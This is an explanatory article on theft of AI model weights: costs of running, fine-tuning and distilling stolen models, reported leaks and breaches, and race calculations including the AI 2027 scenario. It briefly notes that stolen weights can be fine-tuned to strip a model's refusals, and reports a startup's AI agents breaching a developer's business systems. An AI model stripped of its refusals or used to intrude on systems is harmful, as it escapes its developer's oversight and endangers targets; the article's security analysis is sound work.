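# What a Stolen AI Model Would Change in Concentrated and Diffused AI Worlds

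## What does it mean to steal a model, and what are concentrated and diffused AI worlds?

Model theft is the unauthorised copying of a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model's weights. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and they hold most of what makes it useful. Anyone who has them and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. AI companies want to prevent theft for commercial reasons, and governments for security reasons, since a model that finds flaws in a customer's software can also find them in a power company's network. How much a theft would change depends a good deal on who else already has a model nearly as good.

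### Weights, training and running a model

A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has two parts. The architecture specifies the calculations and their order. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations, and they start out more or less random. During training, a computer feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of words, the weights encode grammar, chemistry, programming and much else. Running the model is simpler, because the weights stay fixed while the computer calculates an answer from the user's text.

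Training a model costs far more than running it because it needs much more compute, meaning computing hardware and time on it. In a study of how to protect weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. At that price, GPT-4's training bill would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. Both models are long out of date, but the difference in cost explains why anyone would want to steal weights. They hold the result of training, so a thief has to pay only to run the model.

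According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only the compute to run it and knowledge of its architecture. The architecture is hard to keep secret because many employees need to know it, an engineer can memorize it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. The weights of a leading model are harder to take unnoticed because they fill terabytes.

Weights do not fully reveal how the developer made them. To build the next model, a thief also needs what the field calls algorithmic insights: the training methods, the failed experiments and the tricks for preparing data. How much a lack of these insights and a shortage of compute would hold a thief back is a separate question.

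When someone steals a model by copying its weights, the developer still has the weights and its customers notice nothing. But the developer no longer has exclusive control over who uses the model, at what price and for what. A developer that sells access through its own service can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines. It also can't get the copy back, because the thief can make more copies, sell them or post them online.

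A thief who copies a model can at best match the victim on the day of the theft. Any advantage beyond that has to come from something other than the theft.

Distillation, a related practice, is training one model on the outputs of another. It copies some of the other model's abilities without taking its weights, so it is not theft as defined above.

### The two worlds

The frontier is the capability of the best models that exist at a given time, including unreleased ones. In a concentrated world, one project is well ahead of all others, while in a diffused world, several independent actors have models close to the frontier. These are the ends of a scale, and an industry's position on it depends on the leader's lead, which is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability on its own.

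Whether a world is concentrated or diffused depends on how far apart the leading developers are and who holds the weights, not on the number of companies. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes AI development as concentrated in a small number of private laboratories, which is right in the ordinary sense of the word. But if those laboratories are within months of one another, the world is diffused for the purposes of theft. A world with fifty AI companies would be concentrated if one of them were two years ahead, or if all fifty rented their model from the same supplier, because only the supplier would hold the weights.

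The value of a lead measured in months also depends on how fast AI progresses. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, treats three paths to 2030 as plausible, in which progress slows, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates dramatically, for instance because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A year's lead might mean a somewhat better product if progress slows, but it might amount to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals together, if progress accelerates. That possibility makes a theft from a sole leader look much more consequential than a theft from one firm among several.

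The thief's gain is a different quantity from the victim's lead. It is the gap closed:

gap closed = capability of the stolen model − capability of the best model the thief could already use

with both capabilities expressed in months of progress. The gap closed equals the lead only if the thief is the closest follower and takes the leader's best model. A thief who gets last year's model closes less. A thief who starts further back than the closest follower closes more.

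Which models a criminal "could already use" depends on the task. Anyone with a credit card can rent an excellent model to draft letters, but not to do a job that the developer would refuse or report. For that kind of job, a stolen model should be compared with the best model that nobody is supervising.

So it matters who the thief is. RAND sorts defences into five security levels, based on the attackers each is meant to withstand: amateurs; professional hackers looking for easy targets; criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders; leading state services in their routine operations; and the most capable state services in their top-priority operations.

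### Three kinds of diffusion

"Many actors are near the frontier" can describe three different situations, which people often confuse. One country may have several strong developers, rival countries may each have strong developers, or a developer may have released a strong open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights.

A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a developer in country A has the leading model. The best model that rival country B can build is 18 months behind it, and the best open-weight model is 20 months behind. B's intelligence service and a criminal group with no model of its own each consider stealing the leading model. The table gives the gap each thief would close in this starting position, and then after one change at a time.

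| Situation | Gap closed by country B | Gap closed by the criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| One developer in A is far ahead of everyone | 18 months | 20 months |
| Several developers are near the frontier, all in A, all keeping their weights private | 18 months | 20 months |
| A developer in B is 3 months behind the leader | 3 months | 20 months |
| Someone has published weights 4 months behind the leader | 4 months | 4 months |

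The top two rows are identical. Competition inside country A matters a great deal to the companies there, and one of them would now gain little by stealing from another. For anyone outside country A, the world is as concentrated as before. Theft may even be easier for B's service, because it no longer has to break into the best-defended company. If the third-best developer is two months behind the leader and careless about security, stealing from it still closes 16 of the 18 months.

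Diffusion to a rival country reduces what that country can gain from stealing a model, but not what the criminal group can gain. The group has no more access to the private model in B than to the one in A, though it does have one more place to steal from. The same is true of a third country without a strong developer. The claim that theft matters less because "the other side" is close behind therefore applies only to theft by that rival.

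Published weights are the only kind of diffusion in the table that reduces the gain from theft for everybody. RAND points out that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it has no value. Any thief with the hardware to run the open-weight model starts from at least that level of capability. The smaller gain from theft doesn't necessarily make the world safer overall. The criminal group in the bottom row closes only 4 months of its gap by stealing because the open-weight model had already closed the other 16.

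Real situations mix all three, so it helps to ask which thief a claim about a diffused world concerns and which models that thief could already run.

### What a theft can lead to

A theft can have three results, and the size of the gap closed bears on each of them differently.

The mildest outcome is that the lead narrows. The thief gets a better model than it had, but the victim keeps developing and their ranking stays the same. Unless the thief can then keep pace, the benefit also fades, because the stolen copy stays the same while the leading models improve.

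To overtake the victim, the thief has to progress faster after the theft, because copying can at best make them equal. It might do so through more compute, better researchers, fewer scruples about safety or some setback to the victim. Suppose that the victim has moved 3 months ahead by the time the thief has the model running, and that the thief then progresses a quarter faster than the victim. The thief gains a quarter of a month every month and draws level after a year. At equal speed it never catches up. This arithmetic leaves out a great deal, above all the chance that the stolen model itself speeds up the thief's research. Even so, anyone arguing that the thief would overtake the victim has to show that the thief would progress faster, and not only that the stolen model is very good.

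The remaining possibility is that the theft gives a dangerous ability to people who didn't have it. The thief's place in any race is irrelevant here, because a group that wants help with a biological weapon or an attack on a hospital network has no interest in building the next model. The theft matters if the stolen model has the ability and the models the group could already use do not. Closing a 20-month gap may add no danger of this kind if an open-weight model could already do the job, while closing a 2-month gap may add a lot if the ability appeared in those 2 months.

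A single theft can cause more than one of these. A state might steal a model to catch up, then guard its copy poorly and lose it to criminals. An insider might post the weights online, which would give every rival and criminal group the model on the same day.

### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. RAND, however, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The clear case is Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023 while Meta was sharing it with approved researchers. The arguable one is a model from the French company Mistral, which leaked in January 2024. Both leaks meet a broad definition of theft because somebody copied the weights without permission. But the developers had already given copies to outsiders, and no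 thief broke in to take a closely guarded model and keep it.

The closest case since then came in October 2026, when intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs and adapts models for other firms. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, specified that these included unfinished model weights. So criminals probably have reached somebody's weights, but they do not seem to have been looking for them. The same article described the attackers as seeking access tokens, which let the holder use a model at someone else's expense and sell well on underground markets. Half-trained weights belonging to a few customers also fall far short of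 a finished frontier model.

Two better-known incidents that autumn directly involved leading developers. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room. OpenAI said it had no indications that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights (ABC News, 2026, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*). The charge is still untested, with the trial set for 20 January (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Executives discussed confidential research in that room (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*), so a working recorder would more likely have picked up algorithmic insights and business plans than a model.

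Later that month the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents reached data including meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Anthropic said the intrusion had not exposed model weights, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026).

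This record offers little reassurance. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so a victim may never learn of the theft. A victim that does find out has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and an intelligence service that succeeded would be unlikely to announce it. Gekker and colleagues asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first. Better systems for sharing information about incidents came second, which suggests that even insiders doubt they hear about them all.

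There is no documented case of a thief taking a closely guarded frontier model and using it against its developer's interests. Estimates of the consequences therefore have to rely on what weights allow their holder to do and on what happened when rivals stole other technologies.

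## What can a thief do with stolen weights, and what holds it back?

A thief who has copied a model's weights can run the model, train it further for a particular job, use it to teach smaller models, or use it to do AI research. These uses take very different amounts of compute. Two or three servers can run a few copies, while an AI research workforce to match a leading developer's would take more than a million chips.

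### Running the model

To run the model, a thief needs chips, electricity and software that splits the model across the chips. The chips must hold all the weights in fast memory while they calculate, and a large model does not fit on one chip, so serving even one user requires a group of chips.

A stolen model with two trillion weights of one byte each would fill 2 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common chip for running such models, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server contains eight of them, or about 1.13 terabytes. The weights therefore need two servers, which leaves about 256 gigabytes spare. The spare memory limits how many jobs the model can do at once, because the servers must store a record of the text it has read and written so far for each job. If that record takes 50 gigabytes for an agent, meaning a model that works through a long task on its own, two servers can run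 5 agents. All the memory in a third server would be spare, which raises the number to 27. People usually call these agents copies of the model, although all 27 share one set of weights.

To write each token, the chips read through most of their memory, which an H200 can do about 34 times a second. So each agent would write roughly 34 tokens, or 25 words, a second. The hardware is expensive but not out of reach. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, reports in *AI chips* that these chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. At $30,000 apiece, the 24 chips in three servers would cost $720,000.

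By the same arithmetic, a large data center could run a workforce of tens of thousands of agents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, meaning it can do as many calculations per second as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It cost about $6.4 billion and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and differs mainly in its memory, so the site's computing power equals that of 81,000 H200s. In groups of 24, that many H200s could run about 91,000 agents.

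These numbers are rough, and a larger model or a longer task would change them by a factor of several. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, all the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. The Horinger site also uses Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so a thief who had to adapt an American model to the chips would lose time and probably some speed.

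### Fine-tuning and distilling it

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular kind of work. It takes suitable examples, skilled engineers, and more memory than running the model, because the chips have to store several extra numbers for every weight they adjust. A standard setup needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 32 terabytes for the model above, which would fill the memory of about 230 H200s. Another method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which takes little more hardware than running the model. It can adapt the model to a new task or remove the model's trained refusals.

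Good training examples may be harder to get than the chips. But an intelligence service has archives that no AI company has seen, and training a stolen model on them might make it better than the original at the service's own work.

Distillation would give the thief a smaller model that keeps some of the stolen model's ability and runs on cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives results for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students. A distilled model with 32 billion weights, which fits on a single H200, scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion, small enough for a phone, scored 28.9%. These scores probably overstate how much ability distilled models keep, because they often do worse on tasks outside the tests and on recalling facts.

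The training material need not be large. Epoch AI estimates it at around 4 billion tokens for R1. The three servers in the example, which together generate about 900 tokens a second, would produce that much in about seven weeks.

A company can distill a public model without stealing its weights. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Stolen weights still help, because the developer can't cut off the thief's access. The thief can also see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, which is more informative for training than the chosen token alone. But theft makes the biggest difference when the developer keeps its best model for internal use, since outsiders then have no outputs to train on.

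### Speeding up AI research

The most ambitious use is to have the stolen model help build its own successor. The thief would need compute both to run copies of the model as researchers and to run their experiments. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that final training runs account for only a minority of developers' spending on research and development compute. Most of the rest goes to experiments. The thief avoids having to run the experiments behind the stolen model, but would still have to run new ones to build the next.

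The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated in 2025 how tight this limit is. In its model, AI multiplied a developer's research staff by a thousand, with every addition as good as the best human researcher, while the stock of chips stayed the same. Research sped up only 25 times, because the researchers had to wait for chips to test their ideas. This is a model estimate, and nobody has measured the real figure. Even with this limit, a year's progress at 25 times the usual speed would take about two weeks.

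After a theft, the thief and the victim have the same model, so how many AI researchers each can run depends on its chips. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that a developer with ten times its competitor's compute has, in effect, ten times as many AI employees. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected that a leading company at the end of 2027 could run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human speed on just 6% of its compute. That forecast assumes a year or more of efficiency improvements that a model stolen today would lack. A thief with the 91,000 slower agents of the Horinger example would have a formidable research department by any earlier standard, but a small one compared with the leading company's.

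### How much compute a rival state has

Few thieves other than states could run AI research on this scale, and among those states, analysts have studied China's compute the most. In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and expected those shares to hold through 2027. In its scenario, China pools two thirds of its chips in one national project with 10% of the world total, while the leading American project has 15–20% because American companies divide the country's chips among themselves. The leading American project therefore has at most twice the compute of the Chinese one, even though the United States has about five times as many chips as China.

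More recent figures put China lower. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to an October 2026 update in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but that excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by then, about a third of all the compute in China. That implies a Chinese total of around 2 million, or a tenth of the world's roughly 20 million, so the two sources roughly agree. The total could be higher, because neither the ownership figure nor the smuggling estimate includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as lower bounds.

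The figures for single projects are rather different. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, nearly as many as all of China. Anthropic was using about 1.19 million. If China had pooled two thirds of its compute, as in the AI Futures scenario, its project would have had about 1.3 million, more than Anthropic and three quarters as many as OpenAI. It could also have used all of that compute for research if it had no customers, whereas OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users.

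This supports a point in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper counts about 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, but argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough chips in one place for at least one developer to keep up, not the totals. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares the situation to manufacturing, where a country with few production lines can still make one flagship product but can't make many products or sell them everywhere.

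CSIS adds that pooling will stop working when a single frontier model needs millions of chips, which it expects to happen by 2030. That limit may already be approaching. The Horinger site has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Colossus 2 must therefore exceed a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

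A theft makes concentrated compute less important, though, because somebody else has already trained the model. Training a frontier model usually takes a huge cluster, since the chips exchange results constantly, but a thief can run the stolen model on 24 chips in one building and 24 in another. So a country's total compute determines how many stolen agents it can run, while its concentrated compute determines whether it can train a successor. OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026) suggests tracking two similar quantities: how much model output a country can produce at a given quality, and how long its government would need to redirect that capacity in an emergency. A country whose chips all belong to competing companies might have a lot of capacity but need a long time to redirect it.

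A thief who is short of chips can't easily buy more. Factories couldn't keep up with demand for AI chips in 2026, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026). Heim points out that renting is possible, since a customer can use a data center from anywhere and hide behind a shell company. But then the thief has to load the stolen weights onto another company's machines, where somebody may notice them. For China, a change in American export policy would make much more difference. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), considers what would happen if the United States allowed the sale of three million H200s. By the estimates above, that would more than double China's compute.

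### What the weights leave out

Building the next model also takes algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs about eight times as much compute for the same result.

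With the weights, a thief can continue training the model from where the developer stopped. But the weights don't contain the training data, the practice tasks on which the model learned to reason, or the order and settings of the training stages. A thief without these would still have to work out how to build a new model from scratch.

The RAND report extends the institute's earlier work on weights to this know-how. It defines five security levels for insights, matched to the same five classes of attacker, and lists 44 ways insights can get out. The first two levels are good ordinary practice. The third adds formal classification of data, programs against disloyal insiders and divided networks. The fourth and fifth require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and might be impossible without government help. The main principle at every level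 above the first is to let fewer people know the whole recipe.

Insights are harder to protect than weights because they are small and scattered. A developer can keep terabytes of weights on a few guarded servers, but someone can explain the idea behind a new training method in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who thought that even weak attackers could plausibly obtain insights through people. Their report also notes that a company might reasonably protect its weights to the fourth level and its insights only to the second.

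Anyone capable of stealing closely guarded weights could probably also get many of the developer's insights, perhaps by hiring one of its employees. This weakens the argument that a thief would be stuck without the know-how. The AI Futures Project thinks companies pick up one another's methods all the time, and that this is why the large developers in both countries are within about a year of each other. Rivals can also work out a good deal on their own once they know something is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. Several companies also matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months.

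Some knowledge exists only as practical skill, and lacking it has slowed many attempts to copy weapons, but Heim suspects that this matters less in a field as young as AI than in chipmaking. On this evidence, missing insights would delay a well-resourced thief by months, probably not years. Epoch AI estimates that even a developer that learned all of a rival's methods on the day of a release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. The rival would keep improving its own models during that time.

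### How a stolen copy goes stale

Until the thief can build a successor, the stolen copy falls further behind with each new model the victim releases. But how long the copy stays useful depends on when the thief could have had an equally good model without the theft.

If the thief's own developers make a month's worth of progress every month, they will match the stolen model after as many months as the gap it closed. In the earlier example, country B closed an 18-month gap by stealing from a developer far ahead of everyone. If B needs two months to get the model running on its own chips, it has 16 months of use before its own models are as good. If B already has a developer 3 months behind the leader, the same two months of setup leave only one month of use. The compute limit is equally severe in a concentrated and a diffused world, but a stolen copy stays useful for much longer in the concentrated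 one.

The stolen model also becomes expensive by comparison. According to Epoch AI, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold per year. A year after the theft, others may be able to buy the same performance for a thirteenth of the price, while the thief's unmodified copy still needs its 24 chips.

Aging makes a stolen model less useful for some tasks than for others. A thief who uses an old model to find flaws in software is up against defenders who use newer models to fix them. Designing a better battery involves no such opponent, so the design is as good as it would have been when the model was new.

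### Are stolen weights worthless without compute?

Every use above takes some compute, so stolen weights might be nearly worthless without it. The table quantifies this for the two-trillion-weight model, under the assumptions above.

| Use | Chips needed (H200s) | What else the thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sell or publish the weights | None | A buyer, or somewhere to post them |
| Run 5 agents | 16 | Software for running the model |
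| Run 27 agents | 24 | The same |
| Write 4 billion tokens for distillation | 24, for about seven weeks | A smaller model, and chips to train it |
| Fine-tune every weight | About 230 | Examples and experienced engineers |
| Run 91,000 agents | 81,000 | A large data center and its power supply |
| Match OpenAI's compute of December 2025 | 1.7 million | Insights, data and research staff |

The claim holds for the last two rows. Anyone who wants a research workforce or wants to offer the model to a whole economy gets little from the weights without a very large stock of chips, which only a few states and companies have.

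The compute limit may come to apply to more of the table. Newer models often get better answers by reasoning for longer, which takes more compute per task. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an online essay, argues that models that are very expensive to run would be less useful to thieves, and that a terrorist group especially would struggle to get much output from one. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects a rapid increase in the compute used at deployment to make securing weights somewhat less important. If a task took a hundred times as much compute as in the example, 24 chips would do the work of about a quarter of one agent, and the Horinger-sized stock the work of about 900. But Ord stresses that much depends on where developers use the extra compute. If they use it during training to teach the model to reach good answers quickly,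 the benefit is in the weights and the thief gets it too.

The claim is wrong for the upper rows. Selling or publishing the weights takes no chips, and the buyers may have plenty. Running a few agents takes hardware that a prosperous small company could afford. A few agents would help little in overtaking a frontier developer, but they may be all a thief needs to find one serious flaw in a hospital's software, which would do as much damage whether 27 agents or 91,000 found it.

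## Would stealing from a single dominant project overturn the balance of power?

A state that steals from the only project near the frontier gets a model that it might not have built for another year or more. Many people fear that it would then take the leader's place. In Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that America's investment and the work of its best minds won't matter if China can simply steal the weights or the key algorithmic secrets. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

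1. The leader's advantage lies mostly in one file of weights and a small number of methods.
2. A capable state can copy them.
3. Once the copy is running, the state has a model as good as the leader's.
4. Models at this level do most of the work of building their successors, so the state can now build the next model, and the one after that.
5. Whoever first builds a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at every kind of mental work, gains a decisive strategic advantage.
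6. So a state that was far behind can win by stealing once.

Stealing the leading project's weights would not necessarily overturn the balance of power, even if a state could copy them and the first superintelligence would be decisive, which many people dispute. The copy would make the state the leader's equal, but the leader could use the same model to build the same successor, with a head start. The leader's advantage also may not lie only in the weights. Much of the investment that Aschenbrenner has in mind would go into data centers and power plants, which the state would not get by copying the weights.

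### What a thief needs in order to overtake

After a theft both sides have the same model, although not from the same day. Suppose the victim needs W more months to get from that model to superintelligence. The thief spends d months copying the weights and getting them to run, and then works r times as fast as the victim. The victim finishes after W months and the thief after d + W/r months, so the thief finishes first only if

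r > W / (W − d)

If eight months of work remain and copying takes two months, r must exceed 8/6, so the thief must work more than a third faster than the victim. If twenty months remain, the thief must work more than a ninth faster. If only two months remain, the thief can't win at any speed.

This makes a theft hard to time. An early theft leaves the thief plenty of time to overtake the victim, but the stolen model is still far from the goal, and the victim has longer to notice and respond. Waiting gets the thief a much better model but leaves almost no time to use it.

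If the thief works at the victim's speed, it stays d months behind. That is a great improvement for a country that was 18 months behind, and it may be all the country wants. To overtake the victim, the thief needs another advantage, such as more compute, fewer scruples about safety, or continued spying. A thief that reads the victim's research notes and hides its own can use both sides' discoveries, while the victim can use only its own. If the thief makes half as many discoveries as the victim and steals half of the victim's, it keeps pace, provided the two sets don't overlap. They probably would overlap a good deal, since both sides are working on the same problems.

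The victim may also slow down. It might pause to check whether its model is safe, it might lose its supply of new chips, or the thief might sabotage it.

The thief might use the stolen model to discover training methods so efficient that its shortage of compute would no longer matter, which would support the reversal argument. But the victim can use the same model to look for the same methods, and if it has more compute, it can test more ideas. Better methods would help the thief catch up mainly if the easy improvements ran out. The leader would then stall first and the follower would close the gap, producing a tie rather than a reversal.

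A stolen model could overturn the balance of power even if the thief never takes the lead in AI. Suppose a country has more factories, ships and drones than its rival, and is weaker only because its AI is worse. Copying the rival's model would remove that weakness and leave the country's other advantages in place. Better piloting software, for instance, can run on drones it already owns. The country wouldn't need to build a successor to the stolen model, but it would need to get the model into weapons and production lines before the rival's next models restored the gap, and armies tend to adopt new software slowly.

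### A race between X and Y

In an example from an online discussion of model theft, X, a company or country, has a model that can do about 90% of the work of AI research. With X's compute, that model takes 4 months to train a significantly better one, which takes another 4 months to train a superintelligence. Y has a fifth of X's compute, so each step would take Y 20 months with the same model. Without X's weights, Y would need 18 months to build a model as good as X's current one.

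X therefore finishes after 8 months. Y finishes after 18 + 40 = 58 months without the theft and after 40 with it. The theft cuts X's lead from 50 months to 32 by removing the 18 months that came from having the better model. The remaining lead comes from having more chips.

The example assumes that research speed is proportional to compute, which may exaggerate Y's handicap. If speed grew only with the square root of compute, Y would need about 18 months after the theft instead of 40, but X would still win by 10 months.

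But neither side knows these numbers. X gives an 80% chance that each of its own steps will take between 2 and 8 months. It is less sure about Y, and estimates 5 to 80 months per step. Y estimates 10 to 40 months for each of its own steps and 1 to 16 for each of X's. Because these ranges overlap, both sides think Y could finish first.

According to the example, Y could have superintelligence as little as 5 months after a theft. That figure is too low because it covers only one of the two steps. If both steps go as fast as X fears, Y needs 10 months. Without a theft, the example's minimum is 17 months, with 12 for Y to match the model and 5 for one step. Counting both steps raises that minimum to 22 months.

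X loses time for safety work. It needs 8 months at full speed, so it can spend part of its compute on safety research and still finish no later than Y. The table shows how large that part can be.

| What X assumes about Y | Y finishes without theft | X's compute free for safety | Y finishes with theft | X's compute free for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 58 months | 86% | 40 months | 80% |
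| Both steps at the fast end | 22 months | 64% | 10 months | 20% |

If X trusted the central estimates, the theft would hardly change its plans. If it planned for the fast case, it would have to cut its safety share from 64% to 20%. It couldn't easily avoid that cut by negotiating, because neither side can reliably check whether the other is keeping a promise to spend half its compute on safety. All of this assumes that X knows about the theft. If it doesn't, it would do as much safety work as before.

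By a rough calculation, Y has about a 9% chance of finishing first after the theft, compared with less than 1% without it. This treats each range as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and assumes that X's speed is independent of Y's. It also assumes that a side that is slow on one step is equally slow on the other. If the two steps vary independently, Y's chance after the theft falls to about 3%.

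Even 3% may be too high, because much of the uncertainty is about how hard superintelligence is to build, and it is equally hard for both. If X turns out to need 8 months for each step, Y will need 40, and X still wins. Y's chance therefore depends on differences between them, such as chips that X doesn't know about or a method that X has missed. X would find it hard to rule these out. If its leaders believe that losing would end their political system, even a few percent chance of losing could be enough to make them rush.

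### If the thief has more compute

The order changes when Y has more compute than X. In every row of the next table, X needs 8 months.

| Y's compute compared with X's | Y finishes without theft | Y finishes with theft | Result after the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 58 months | 40 months | X wins by 32 months |
| Half | 34 months | 16 months | X wins by 8 months |
| Equal | 26 months | 8 months | Tie |
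| Double | 22 months | 4 months | Y wins by 4 months |

In these figures, Y runs the model on the day it steals it. If Y takes two months to get it running, the tie becomes a win for X, and Y needs over a third more compute than X to come first.

If the thief has twice X's compute, the theft does reverse the order, since X would otherwise have won by 14 months. But it would be strange for a country with that much compute to have a model 18 months behind the leader's. Something other than chips must have held it back, perhaps poor methods or too few good researchers, and stolen weights would fix only part of that.

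A more realistic danger is that X has more compute than Y but uses some of it for something else. By the estimates in the previous section, a Chinese project with two thirds of the country's chips would have had about three quarters of OpenAI's compute in December 2025. If Y had that share of X's compute, it would finish after about 13 months, including two to get the model running. X would easily finish first if it used all of its compute. But OpenAI was using about half of its compute to serve customers, and if X kept doing the same, it would need 16 months and lose. X could cut its customers off, but that would badly hurt its business, and it would have no reason to do so unless it knew about the theft.

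### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed published story of such a theft. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, and describes its story as one of many possible futures. The story can't be evidence of what a theft would do, but it is useful because writing it meant choosing numbers and making them fit together.

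In the story, an American company called OpenBrain leads China's DeepCent by about six months in mid-2026. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. So the leadership has to decide whether to take Agent-1, the current model, or wait for a better one. Early in 2026 Agent-1 would speed up China's research by nearly 50%, whereas its successor, Agent-2, triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. China waits and steals Agent-2 in February 2027.

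A monitoring system detects the transfer. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks fail to do serious damage because China has moved much of its compute to an isolated site. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails. Its spies collect algorithmic secrets, but these are of little use to a country without a serious AI project.

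By August, the theft and continued spying on OpenBrain's methods have cut DeepCent's lag from six months to about two. DeepCent gets no closer because it has only half of OpenBrain's compute and works at about half its pace. It has also lost its last spy and must now train its own models, so AI 2027 predicts that the gap will widen. The American government could also give OpenBrain the data centers of the other American companies, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. DeepCent would then have a fifth of its rival's compute, as Y does.

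Two months sounds like a near tie, but the months have changed in value. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, lists how many times faster each side's AI makes its algorithmic research:

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain | DeepCent | OpenBrain's figure divided by DeepCent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
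| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |

After the theft, DeepCent narrows the gap slightly for a few months, and then OpenBrain pulls away. OpenBrain's research runs at 10 times the normal human pace in June and 25 times in August, so a two-month lead is worth roughly two to four years of ordinary research, compared with about one year for the six-month lead of 2026. On these assumptions, the theft shortens OpenBrain's lead in calendar time, but its lead in capability still grows. This result depends heavily on how much AI speeds up its own development, which is the most speculative part of the scenario.

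### Would China steal only once?

Some readers found it implausible that China would steal a model only once. One of the scenario's authors later agreed that China might well take Agent-3 or Agent-4 too, and called the choice a toss-up. The scenario includes only one theft for two main reasons. OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another attempt much harder and slower, and DeepCent had less to gain because it was by then only two or three months behind.

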